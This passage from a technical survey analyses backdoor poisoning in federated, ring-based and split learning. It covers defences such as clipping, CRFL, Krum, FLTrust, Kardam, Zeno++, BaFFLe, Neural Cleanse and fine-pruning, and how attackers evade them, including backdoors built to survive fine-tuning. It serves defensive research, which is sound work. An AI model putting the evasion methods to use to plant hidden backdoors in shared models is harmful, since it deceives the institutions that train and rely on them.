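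The paper's experiment on handwritten digits had 20 clients, and the attacker scaled its update by 10 and poisoned 5% of each batch. With vote shares of 70% and 10%, the formula gives a maximum trigger size of about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a trigger of size 1, and turning a two-by-two black square white is a trigger of size 2. The certificate would therefore cover the single pixel but not the square.

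$P$ should make the certificate stronger as honest rounds follow the attack. But in these experiments $\rho_t$ was at least 2 and $\sigma$ was 0.01, so each factor in $P$ was almost exactly 1 and the later rounds had almost no effect on the certificate.

The proof also assumes a convex loss, so Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a model with a single layer. The theorem covers attackers who train in the ordinary way on poisoned data and then scale their update, but not those who edit parameters directly. When Fang and Chen used CRFL on a neural network, the noise that stopped their attack in most rounds reduced clean accuracy by nearly half.

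### The same budget in turn

None of these papers tested clipping or noise in sequential training, so the following is analysis. Clipping is a natural candidate because it can be applied to one update at a time, but the bound has to change. Sequential training doesn't average updates, so a client whose update has length $S$ moves the model by $S$, rather than by $S/10$ as it would in an average of ten updates.

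With ten clients, clipping every turn at $S/10$ restores the limits of one parallel round. The attacker can then move the model by at most $0.1S$ per pass, and the nine honest clients can together move it by up to $0.9S$ if their updates all point in the same direction.

Dividing the bound among the clients slows training, and fast progress per pass is one of the main reasons to train in turn. With a bound of $S$ per turn, nine honest turns could have moved the model by up to $9S$ in a pass. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a bound of 3 with 30 clients would become 0.1 per turn, and clipping would then shorten an honest update of length 2 by 95%. Training would slow less if turns were short, like the five training steps in Li and Lyu's experiments, because honest updates might then fit within the bound. A group could also choose a bound in between, such as $S/3$.

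This comparison assumes that each client gets one turn per pass, so an attacker who joins under three names can change the model up to three times as much. It also assumes that someone enforces the bound. The bound limits only the attacker's own change to the model. Later clients in the same pass start from the altered model, so their updates may change too, whereas other clients' updates in the same parallel round would not.

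The changes add up over many passes. If honest training does nothing to remove the backdoor, $T$ passes allow a total change of up to $0.1ST$, the same as $T$ parallel rounds. A backdoor that needs a change of length $2S$ then takes at least 20 passes.

If honest training does remove some of it, the simple model of forgetting gives an estimate. Suppose an honest turn normally leaves 90% of the attacker's change. If clipping shrinks honest updates to a tenth of their length, they also remove only about a tenth as much, so each turn leaves 99%. The attacker adds $0.1S$ per pass, and its total change just after its turn settles at

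$$\frac{0.1S}{1-0.99^{9}} \approx 1.16S$$

The change falls to about $1.06S$ by the attacker's next turn. In parallel training with the bound $S$, it settles at $1.11S$, so the protection is almost the same. If honest updates are too short to be clipped, each turn still leaves 90% of the change, and the sequential peak is only $0.16S$.

The tighter bound also makes the order of turns less important. With a bound of $S$ per turn, an attacker who trains last can add a change of length $S$ that nobody corrects before the group deploys the model. With a bound of $S/10$, that change is a tenth as long. Three attackers who train last can add a total of $0.3S$, the same as three attackers could add in the final parallel round.

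### Noise accumulates

Noise behaves differently because independent random errors partly cancel in an average. If ten clients' updates each have noise with standard deviation $s$ per parameter, the noise in their average has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.32s$. Over ten sequential turns, the same noise adds up to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}\,s$, or about $3.2s$, ten times as much as in the average.

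But differential privacy sets the noise in proportion to the bound. If the bound per turn falls to $S/10$, the noise per turn falls to $s/10$, and the noise over ten turns again adds up to $0.32s$. So sequential training can match parallel training that adds noise to every update, but not parallel training in which a trusted server adds noise once to the sum, because averaging then reduces the noise to $0.1s$.

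The group might be able to add less noise after a client that trains early in the pass, because it adds noise nine more times after later turns. But it adds noise only once after the last client's update, and that client may be an attacker.

### Would a certificate survive?

The theorem that links differential privacy to robustness holds regardless of how a training procedure achieves its $\epsilon$, so it applies to sequential training without a new proof, but $\epsilon$ must be calculated differently. If an honest party clips the update and adds noise after every turn, each pass uses each client's data once, as does a parallel round in which every client takes part. Parallel training can reduce $\epsilon$ by picking clients at random, but a ring in which every client trains in every pass cannot reduce it this way.

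CRFL's proof would have to be adapted for a chain. It compares two hypothetical training runs, one with the attack and one without. In the round of the attack, every honest client starts from the same model in both runs and so sends the same update. These updates cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. In a chain, the clients after the attacker start from different models in the two runs, so their updates no longer cancel.

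One repair is to clip the model and add noise after every turn. Each turn then counts as a CRFL round with a single client, and the rest of the proof applies with the attacker's weight $a$ equal to 1. In the handwritten-digit example, $a\gamma$ was $0.05\times10=0.5$. An attacker in a chain who does not scale their update has $a\gamma=1$, which halves the largest certified trigger from about 1.3 to 0.64, too small to cover a single white pixel. Scaling the update would reduce the certified size further.

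If the group adds noise only at the end of each pass, the argument needs a different step in place of cancellation. For the convex, smooth losses that CRFL assumes, two models that train on the same batches with a small enough learning rate never move further apart. The honest turns after the attack therefore cannot widen the gap between the two runs, and the certificate again holds with $a=1$.

This guarantee does not hold for neural networks. If $H$ is the largest curvature of the loss, each training step can widen the gap by a factor of up to $1+\eta H$. With $\eta H=0.001$, the gap can grow by a factor of up to 2.6 over nine turns of 105 steps. CRFL's proof for parallel training doesn't cover neural networks either, so this growth is an additional obstacle to extending it.

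### Who can enforce a bound?

In parallel training, the server clips individual updates if it can see them. Secure aggregation hides them from the server, so Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could instead prove cryptographically that their updates are within the bound. They considered how to do this efficiently an open research problem.

In sequential training, a server that relays the model between clients can keep a copy of the model it sent, subtract it from the model the client returns, and clip the difference. The server can also add the noise.

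Without a server, the next client has to clip the update. It receives only the finished model, so it cannot measure how much its predecessor changed unless it also has the previous checkpoint. This checkpoint must not come from the predecessor, who could alter it to make a large change look small. Each client could instead send its model to the next two clients, which would double the traffic.

Two dishonest clients in a row would defeat this arrangement. The second does not clip the first one's update, and the honest client after them can compare only the two models they produced. To limit both updates, it needs the checkpoint from before the first one's turn. In general, clients have to keep checkpoints that reach back further than the longest run of attackers. Comparing checkpoints also reduces privacy, because it exposes each client's individual update, which an ordinary handover mixes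 with everyone else's.

In U-shaped split learning, the server can limit how much the backbone's weights change during a client's turn, but it never sees the head and tail. An attacker could put its changes there, so the next client would have to clip the changes to those parts, again using an earlier checkpoint.

The server could also clip the gradients that a client sends across the cut, but this limits each message rather than the total change over a whole turn. For vertical partitioning, *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes a backdoor that remained effective when the defender clipped gradients, which is some evidence that clipping may not be enough.

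## Why comparing clients' updates breaks down when they take turns

Most aggregation rules, including the median and Krum but not clipping, compare updates with each other. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) argues that such defences don't apply when clients take turns. The paper is about U-shaped split learning, but most of its argument also covers clients who pass a whole model round a ring.

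Comparing clients' updates breaks down for three reasons when clients take turns training a model. First, the server cannot see the training data. Second, each client starts from a different base model, so the updates are not comparable. Third, by the end of a pass, later clients have already built on any poisoned model.

### No access to the data

Lack of access to the data is the weakest of the three reasons, because a server in parallel federated learning doesn't see the data either, and defences such as the median, Krum and FLAME work without it.

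Losing the ability to compare clients' updates matters more in U-shaped split learning than in cyclic weight transfer. In U-shaped split learning, the server cannot test the model even if it has 100 clean photographs of road signs, because the clients hold the model's head and tail. In cyclic weight transfer, the next client receives the complete model and can test it on its own labelled photographs.

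### Different starting points

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and its best value for every client is 4. In each turn, an honest client moves the parameter halfway from its current value to 4. Four honest clients in turn take it to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, so their updates are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. All four did the same thing with the same data, but a rule that scores updates as more suspicious the further they are from the median (0.75) would give the first client the highest score.

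A fifth client tries to plant a backdoor that requires a value of 4.5. It starts from 3.75, so it sends an update of 0.75, which is the median of the honest updates. In parallel training, all five clients would have started from 0, and the honest ones would each have sent an update of 2 while the attacker sent 4.5.

Comparing the finished models instead of the updates doesn't help. The five models are 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4.5, and the first honest model is still further from the median of 3.5 than the attacker's is. The problem is worse in real networks because their losses are not convex, so two clients with identical data can move in different directions if they start from different models. FoolsGold, a defence that penalises clients whose updates look too similar, has the same problem because two attackers with the same goal send different updates if they start from different models.

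### Can earlier turns replace a round?

If the attacker instead waits for ten honest turns, the parameter is by then within 0.004 of its best value, and the largest of the last four updates is about 0.03. The attacker would then need an update of about 0.5, which would be obvious. So a server could compare each update with those from the previous pass once the model has nearly stopped changing.

But this assumes that all clients have the same best value. Suppose two clients alternate, one with a best value of 5 and the other with 3. The parameter then keeps swinging between about 3.67 and 4.33, with updates of +0.67 and −0.67, and an attacker who sends 0.6 looks normal. The server could instead compare each client's update with the one it sent in the previous pass, since an honest client's updates would repeat. That might reveal a client that turns dishonest later, but not one that was dishonest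 from the start.

Rieger and colleagues' own defence, SafeSplit, compares the backbone's changes over the most recent turns, which shows that such comparisons can be useful. They also found that the gap between honest and malicious clients' scores was widest while the model was still learning and narrowed as accuracy levelled off, which casts doubt on the idea that comparison gets easier late in training. Perhaps the attackers' changes shrank too, whereas the attacker in the example still needs a change of about 0.5 once the model has settled.

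Rieger and colleagues also tested three defences from parallel training. They applied Krum to the distances between backbone updates and added their own rollback mechanism to FreqFed, which clusters updates by their low-frequency components. The third, clipping with noise, needed no adaptation. In a test with non-IID data, only SafeSplit reduced the attack success rate to zero, and clipping with noise also lowered clean accuracy.

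This is only one comparison, run by the designers of the winning defence, but Krum has another disadvantage in a chain. The update it selects may come from several turns ago, and going back to that model discards the work honest clients have done since. In the four-client example, Krum with $f=0$ selects the update of 0.5, so the group would go back from 3.75 to 3.5.

### Later clients inherit the damage

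In parallel training, a server can wait until every client has finished, discard the suspicious updates and average the rest. In sequential training, if the server waits until all ten clients have finished and then finds that the third was dishonest, the seven after it have all continued training a poisoned model. The server can either discard their work or keep part of the backdoor. If each honest turn leaves 90% of the attacker's change, as in the simple model of forgetting, 48% would remain after those seven turns.

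Repeating the pass without the dishonest client isn't safe either. Rieger and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls several clients could attack the repeated pass through one that had behaved well the first time. Shabbir and colleagues also list collusion between clients as a weakness of sequential split learning.

A rule that always rejects at least one client may prevent any pass from finishing. In Dao and colleagues' rounds without attackers, FLAME removed 39.3% of updates. If a defence rejected each turn independently at that rate, ten clients would complete a pass without a rejection less than 1% of the time.

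These are good reasons to check after every turn, when rejecting an update discards only one client's work. But the server then has fewer updates to compare. When the third client finishes, the server can compare its update with only two others from that pass, and any more must come from earlier passes.

### Judging gradients as they arrive

Asynchronous training has a similar problem. The server applies each client's gradient as soon as it arrives, without waiting for a round to finish, so "there is nothing to compare to or aggregate" (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019, *Zeno++*). Researchers have worked on this since at least 2018, but mostly against attackers who want to stop the model from learning at all, so their results are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

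Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, introduced a defence called Kardam, which measures how quickly gradients change as the model moves:

$$\hat K = \frac{\|g_t-g_{t-1}\|}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|}$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ are successive models, $g_t$ is the new gradient, and $g_{t-1}$ is the one the server applied before it. A smooth loss limits how large the ratio $\hat K$ can be. Each client also computes such a ratio from its last two gradients and the models it used for them. To tolerate $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, the server accepts the new gradient only if $\hat K$ is no larger than the cutoff between the $n-f$ smallest of these client ratios and the rest.

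Kardam divides the change in the gradient by the distance the model moved, which corrects for different starting points. In the one-parameter example, with updates in place of gradients, the honest updates fall from 2 to 1 while the model moves by 2, then from 1 to 0.5 while it moves by 1, so the ratio is 0.5 both times. The attacker's update of 0.75 follows one of 0.25, and the model moved by only 0.25 in between, so its ratio is 2. Kardam would reject it, although it was the median update.

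The two honest clients with best values of 3 and 5 also produce a ratio of 2, because their updates differ by 1.33 and the model moves by 0.67 between them. Kardam's theory assumes that honest gradients are unbiased estimates of the same true gradient, but they are not when clients have different data.

Kardam also did badly in later tests. Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten clients, some of whom sent their gradients reversed and multiplied by ten. Kardam rejected all the malicious gradients but also nearly 99% of the honest ones, and it did worse than training only on the 2,500 images the server held. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) also reports that Kardam filtered out roughly equal shares of honest and malicious gradients under a similar attack. In theory, a group of ten clients using Kardam to guard against three attackers loses 30% of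 its updates even when all ten are honest.

Kardam's second filter limits how often the same few clients can contribute. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that some limit is necessary, because no method can withstand even a single attacker if delays are unbounded and one client may send any number of gradients in a row. The filter ensures that honest clients sent at least $f+1$ of any $2f+1$ consecutive accepted gradients. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls the filter too harsh for asynchronous systems, and Damaskinos and colleagues concede that it can lead to a shuffled round-robin schedule.

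That is no loss for a ring, because its clients already take turns in order. With more than $3f$ clients in a fixed ring, any $2f+1$ consecutive turns belong to different clients, at most $f$ of which are dishonest. This protection fails if an attacker can join under several names, and it doesn't limit how much a client does during its turn.

### A reference for each turn

Zeno++ avoids comparing clients by giving the server a small validation set. The server computes a gradient $v$ on this set, rescales the client's gradient $g$ to the same length, and accepts it if

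$$\gamma\langle v,g\rangle - \rho\|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

The first term estimates how much the step would reduce the validation loss, with $\gamma$ as the learning rate. The constants $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ set how strict the test is. Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, this is a test of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

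In the main experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.1, $\rho$ was 0.002 and $\epsilon$ was 0.1. If $v$ has length 1, the cosine must be at least −0.08, so an update at right angles to the validation gradient passes. A backdoor that barely affects ordinary photographs could produce such an update. When $\|v\|^2$ falls below about 0.098, as it might near convergence, the threshold drops below −1 and every update passes, but the damage is limited because the server has also shrunk the update to the length of $v$.

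Zeno++ made progress against the reversed gradients even when eight of the ten clients were dishonest, a case in which Kardam failed. Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients.

FLTrust could work in a chain for the same reason, although Rieger and colleagues did not test it. It needs a reference update that starts from the same base model as the client's update. A server that relays the model can compute one by training that base model on its root data. Clients' different starting points are then not a problem, because each update has its own reference.

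The trust score loses most of its effect, though, because FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, and with only one client the score cancels out. In the earlier example, the shrunken update of (0.6, 0.8) had a weight of 0.6, but in a chain the server would apply it in full. The rule then only accepts or rejects an update and sets its length. The server could skip the division and keep the weight of 0.6, but training would be slower.

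### Borrowing information from earlier updates

A server without clean data can use a record of earlier updates instead. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* that a robust rule needs side information, such as clean data or a record of earlier updates, if it processes updates separately and then averages the results.

Suppose a rule applies a fixed function $A$ to each update and averages the outputs. If all clients are honest and send the same update $x$, the result should be $x$, so $A(x)=x$. Since this must hold for every $x$, the rule is plain averaging, and one attacker can move the result anywhere.

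Their main example of a workable rule is centred clipping. The server chooses an anchor $a$, based on the average of the previous round's first gradients, and limits how far each new one can be from it:

$$A(x) = a + \mathrm{clip}_\tau(x-a)$$

In a ring, the rule could use the average update from the previous pass as its anchor, but this is safe only when updates change little from pass to pass. In the one-parameter example, the first four updates average 0.94, and the next honest client should send 0.125. With $\tau = 0.5$, the rule would replace this update with 0.44, which would move the parameter from 3.75 to 4.19, past its best value.

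Otsuka and colleagues deal with this by restarting every client from the same model at the beginning of each round, which restores the common base model that a ring lacks. Within a round, their method, Throttle, gives less and less weight to repeated gradients from the same client, so fast attackers cannot flood the server. In tests on handwritten digits with 5 attackers among 25 clients, Throttle withstood flooding well. But under an attack based on *Fall of Empires*, its accuracy was only about 60%, compared with 94% and 96% for two older methods that use momentum.

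Those older methods make it possible to compare updates again, in different ways. Buffered asynchronous SGD collects gradients in several buffers on the server and then applies a robust rule across them. This wouldn't suit a ring, because the model has to stay unchanged while the buffers fill, so several clients would train from the same model in parallel instead of taking turns.

The other method, from *Weight for Robustness* (2025), combines each new gradient with the latest ones from the other clients and weights them to allow for their age. A server could do something similar with the most recent turn of every client in a ring. The theory requires fewer than half of all updates to come from dishonest clients, which means that most clients must be honest if each gets one turn per pass. But an asynchronous update is typically a single gradient, while a turn may contain hundreds of training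 steps, so the models that clients start from can be much further apart in a ring.

### A model that travels between nodes

In *Basil*, Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021) designed a robust method specifically for training round a ring without a server. Each node stores models from several earlier nodes, measures how well they perform and uses the results to filter out dishonest nodes. On IID data, accuracy was up to about 16 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method for robust serverless training. Because training round a ring is slow, they also proposed Basil+, which runs several rings in parallel.

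Basil doesn't need clients' updates to be comparable, because a node can test all the stored models on the same data. It also partly deals with contaminated successors, since a node can ignore its immediate predecessor and continue from an older model. But a backdoored model can pass the test. If it has had more training than the honest models, it may even perform best, and the node would then select it.

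*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) describes another check that a receiving client could use. In its system, LiuBei, clients check the models they receive because some servers may be dishonest. One filter, based on the same idea as Kardam's, checks how fast the model grows relative to the gradients. A dishonest server can fool this filter with a carefully chosen model far from the correct ones, so a second filter limits the distance between successive models.

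In a ring, the distance limit would work much like clipping by the next client and would need the previous checkpoint for the same reason.

### Split models trained in parallel

Split federated learning removes much of the problem, because the clients' parts of the network start each round from the same model and a server can combine them with the median or Krum.

In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers knew the honest clients' gradients and pushed the average honest update as far in a harmful direction as the aggregation rule allowed. They aimed to lower accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. The table shows by how many percentage points the attack reduced the accuracy of two image networks on CIFAR-10. The cut determined how much of the network each client held.

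| Network and client's share | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small part | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| AlexNet, medium part | 29.4 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet, large part | 41.4 | 29.1 |
| AlexNet, whole network (federated) | 49.3 | 29.2 |
| VGG11, small part | 14.7 | 6.8 |
| VGG11, medium part | 40.9 | 36.9 |
| VGG11, large part | 46.0 | 39.5 |
| VGG11, whole network (federated) | 47.0 | 39.5 |

Khan and colleagues summarise this as a fivefold reduction in damage compared with federated learning. That is about right for AlexNet with the trimmed mean when clients hold a small part of the model, but the advantage nearly disappears when they hold a large part. The researchers attribute this pattern to the number of parameters the attacker can change.

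However, the attackers changed only the client part, and the aggregation rules protected only that part. In the version Khan and colleagues studied, the server trained its own part on every client's activations without aggregating separate copies of it. They left attacks through the activations to future work.

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) included such attacks. In its default set-up, ten clients, two of them malicious, trained a ResNet-18 network on handwritten digits for 100 epochs. The attackers altered their images, labels, activations or client-side parameters, or combined two of these methods. The table shows accuracy with some of the defences. Guessing would achieve roughly 10%.

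| Defence | No attack | Images | Parameters | Activations | Images and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.9% | 10.1% | 44.7% | 96.9% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.6% | 11.1% | 64.8% | 94.9% | 11.0% |
| Median | 93.8% | 46.4% | 62.9% | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Krum | 96.7% | 76.8% | 15.9% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| FLTrust | 96.5% | 76.5% | 48.7% | 94.4% | 73.4% |
| HealSplit | 97.2% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 93.9% |

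In HealSplit, the server links similar activations in a graph and looks for groups that are tightly connected to each other but isolated from the rest. It replaces suspicious activations with artificial ones from a generative network, after a second network has checked that the replacements fit the label. The server needs the labels for this, so the method would not work unchanged in U-shaped split learning. When attackers adapted their activations to the graph test, accuracy fell noticeably but remained higher than with the strongest competing defence.

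Xie and Lyu say that the adapted defences are less effective because the server lacks complete model updates. That is plausible, since an attack can reach the server's part of the network through the activations, where a rule for averaging the clients' parts has no effect. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because they didn't test the same attackers against the same rules with complete updates.

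Some failures probably have other causes. Altered activations did no harm under plain averaging, but accuracy was about 25 points lower with Krum and 28 points lower with the median, so in those cases the defences themselves seem to have lowered accuracy. The settings may also have weakened some rules. Xie and Lyu give the parameter for Krum and the trimmed mean as 10, with no unit. If this means 10%, both rules were set to handle one attacker when there were two.

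### Which rules carry over

The table applies these results to the aggregation rules and clipping. "In turn" covers both a ring and U-shaped split learning with one client at a time. "Experiment" means researchers tried the rule in that arrangement. All the experiments in parallel split training concerned attacks on accuracy, not backdoors.

| Rule | What it needs | Does turn-taking supply it? | Does a split model supply it? | Basis of the verdict |
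|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Several updates from one base model, mostly honest | No. Recent turns are a rough substitute when the model changes slowly | Only for client parts trained in parallel | In turn: argument. Split in parallel: experiment |
| Trimmed mean | The same, plus a limit on the share of attackers | No, as for the median | Only for client parts trained in parallel | In turn: argument. Split in parallel: experiment |
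| Krum and Multi-Krum | Several updates from one base model with little scatter, plus a chosen $f$ | No. An adapted Krum did not stop a backdoor | Only for client parts trained in parallel | Krum: experiment in both. Multi-Krum: argument |
| FLTrust | Clean data and a reference update from the client's base model | Yes, if whoever checks has both, but the trust score cancels out | Only if the server can run the whole network, which rules out the U-shape | In turn: argument. Split in parallel: experiment |
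| FLAME | Several models from one base model, with honest ones pointing in similar directions | No | Only for client parts trained in parallel | Argument |
| Clipping | One update, its base model and a bound | Yes, if someone trustworthy has the previous checkpoint | The server can clip the backbone. The next client must clip the head and tail | In turn: experiment on the backbone, where clipping with noise did not stop a backdoor. Head and tail: argument |

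## Testing and repairing one model at a time

Some defences examine a single model, so they don't require several clients to train at once, but they need the complete model and some labelled data. In cyclic weight transfer, the next client in the ring has both, but in U-shaped split learning no party has both.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) reviews defences that do more than measure a model's accuracy on clean data. These defences either look for signs of a backdoor or try to remove one, sometimes without checking whether it exists. Gao, Doan and colleagues concluded that no single defence stopped every type of backdoor.

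The main methods are BaFFLe, Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and shadow learning. Their designers tested them on finished models or in parallel training, not with clients taking turns, so the discussion of sequential training below is analysis rather than experimental results. The closest experiment is Basil's, but its nodes test stored models for performance, not for backdoors.

### Voting on a new model

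Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, had clients test each new shared model before the server accepted it:

1. The server combines the clients' updates and sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, together with the last 21 models it accepted.
2. Each client runs its own labelled data through all these models. For every class, it calculates the share of its examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get this label. It records how much each share changes from one model to the next.
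3. The client gives the newest set of changes an outlier score, which is high if the changes lie far from earlier ones. It votes to reject the model if the score is above the recent average.
4. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and continues from the previous one.

Checking each class separately can reveal side effects that average accuracy hides, like the drop on speed-limit signs in the yellow-square experiment.

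Dishonest clients can lie when they vote, and honest ones can miss a backdoor because their data don't show its side effects. In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues saw, half of the voters misjudged a poisoned model. The number of votes needed to reject a model must be larger than the number of liars, or the liars could block good models, but no larger than the number of honest clients who notice the attack. If half of the honest clients miss it, a panel of ten can include at most three liars.

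In experiments on CIFAR-10, a single attacker used model replacement to make a nearly finished model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. When five votes were needed to reject a model, the clients caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2 to 3% of honest models. A server testing alone on its own small dataset also caught every attack, but wrongly rejected 11 to 19% of honest models.

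Some attackers knew about the test and adjusted their updates until the updates passed it on the attackers' own data. The server alone missed up to a third of these attacks, while the clients missed at most 11%, probably because attackers cannot predict how a model will behave on data they have never seen.

The perfect score on handwritten characters is less impressive because the attacker relabelled an entire class. This is label flipping, which an ordinary accuracy test would expose. The clients also missed all of these attacks when they had half as much history to compare with. All the attacks were sudden, and an attacker who poisons the model slowly would probably change the error rates less between rounds.

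BaFFLe doesn't inspect individual updates, so it works with secure aggregation, and it doesn't need clients to share a base model within a round. But it does need error rates to be steady from one model to the next, and in a ring, every honest turn on non-IID data changes the error rates of some classes. A backdoor's side effects would be hard to detect among accuracy swings as wide as those Nuding saw in early passes. The test would probably work better late in training, once the swings have shrunk.

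The next client in the ring could run the test alone if it had the earlier checkpoints, which would put it in much the same position as the server with its small dataset. If one tester wrongly rejects 11 to 19% of honest turns, ten honest clients complete a pass without a rejection only 12 to 30% of the time. With ten voters, they do so 75 to 81% of the time, but the ring has to wait for a vote after every turn. Each voter also has to download about 200 megabytes of earlier models, compared with 10 megabytes for a single model.

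In U-shaped split learning, a client can run the test with the server's help by sending test photographs through the head, backbone and tail, as in ordinary training. To compare the result with earlier models, the client needs old copies of all three parts.

### Searching for the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), start from the observation that a small patch can send any input to the target class of a backdoored model, whereas other classes require larger changes. For each class $y_t$ in turn, they search for the smallest patch that makes the model $f$ assign clean images to that class. A patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of an image $x$:

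$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term of the minimised sum measures how far the model's output is from $y_t$, and the second penalises large masks. The search adjusts the patch by gradient descent and leaves the model unchanged.

This gives one patch size $s_i$ per class, and the defender looks for a size that is unusually small:

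$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. Suppose seven classes have patch sizes of 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 95 and the MAD is 10, so the class with size 20 has an index of about 5. Wang and colleagues flag small patches with an index above 2. With three classes, as in the road-sign example, the test compares each size with only two others, so it is much less reliable.

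They tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. They had also considered looking for errors skewed towards the target class, a cue similar to BaFFLe's, but this consistently failed on one of their traffic-sign models.

The reconstructed patch also helps repair the model. Wang and colleagues added it to a fifth of the images in a small clean set, kept the correct labels and trained the model on the set for one epoch. On traffic signs, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.1% and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. Training on clean images without the patch left the success rate at 95.7%.

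The search works best for one small patch. On traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide, the test failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels or when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own triggers. Nine triggers for the same class took three rounds of detection and repair. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that such searches assume a fixed pattern and miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) similarly object that the searches miss backdoors that target a few specific images, because these have no trigger to reconstruct. Edge-case backdoors, in which the rare input is itself the trigger, would probably escape the search too.

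Any client in a ring could run Neural Cleanse on the model it receives, provided its data include enough classes. A company that has only photographs of stop signs could search for patches that affect stop signs, but it couldn't check the other signs. The search is also slow. On a face model with 1,283 classes, it took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut. Ten clients training for 100 passes take 1,000 turns, so checking the model after every turn would take 54 days even with the shortcut.

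It makes more sense to test and repair the finished model than to make repairs during training, because an attacker who gets another turn in the next pass can put the backdoor back. Every client in cyclic weight transfer can get a complete copy of the finished model, so an honest hospital can test and repair its own copy without trusting anyone else.

The search is also possible in U-shaped split learning. In an ordinary training step, the server sends the client the gradient at the first cut, and the client could continue backpropagating to the pixels of the patch. But the server has to cooperate and leave the backbone unchanged during the search.

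### Pruning and fine-tuning

A defender can repair a model without reconstructing the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the finding that some neurons become active only when the trigger is present. The defender records each neuron's average activation in a late layer on clean examples, then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a set limit. With an allowed loss of about four percentage points in clean accuracy, pruning cut attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on spoken digits and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

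An attacker can prepare for this by making the backdoor use the same neurons that ordinary inputs activate. Lowering the success rate of such an attack on spoken digits to 13% also reduced clean accuracy by 55%.

Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little more on clean data. It often fails on its own, for the same reason that honest turns may not remove a backdoor. If a neuron is inactive on every clean example, its gradient is zero and training leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore prune the inactive neurons first and then fine-tune, which can change a backdoor that uses neurons also activated by ordinary inputs. The table gives attack success rates.

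| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Prepared for pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Prepared for pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Prepared for pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

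Fine-pruning hardly affected clean accuracy in these tests, although Neural Cleanse reports that fine-pruning quickly damaged a traffic-sign model in its own tests. The attack still succeeded 29 to 37% of the time on traffic signs, partly because any wrong answer counted as a success, which made the attacker's goal easier.

In a ring, every honest turn already fine-tunes the model. Nuding's traffic-sign backdoor survived 19 honest turns in every pass, so one more round of training on similar data is unlikely to help much. Pruning would do something that further training doesn't, but the client doing it has to decide which neurons are unnecessary. If only one hospital has patients with a rare disease, the neurons that recognise it may look inactive on every other hospital's data. Clients could each report their activations and agree to remove only neurons that are inactive for all of them,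 but an attacker could then protect its backdoor by falsely reporting that the backdoor's neurons are active.

In U-shaped split learning, the server can prune more easily than it can run the other tests. It can measure how active the backbone's neurons are on every client's data, but it needs a client's labels to measure how much accuracy pruning removes. An attacker could keep the backdoor's neurons active by sending images with the trigger during its turn.

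### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues warned that an attacker might find a model from which fine-tuning leads only to other backdoored models. Pham, Ta and colleagues built such models in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024). "Sequential" in the title refers to two training tasks that one attacker carries out in a row, not to clients taking turns. The attacker controls all the training and gives the victim a finished model.

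In the first task the model learns the backdoor, and in the second it trains on clean data while the attacker tries to preserve the backdoor. The attacker aims for a flat region of the loss, where small parameter changes make little difference. Fine-tuning then produces gradients too small to move the model far enough to lose the backdoor.

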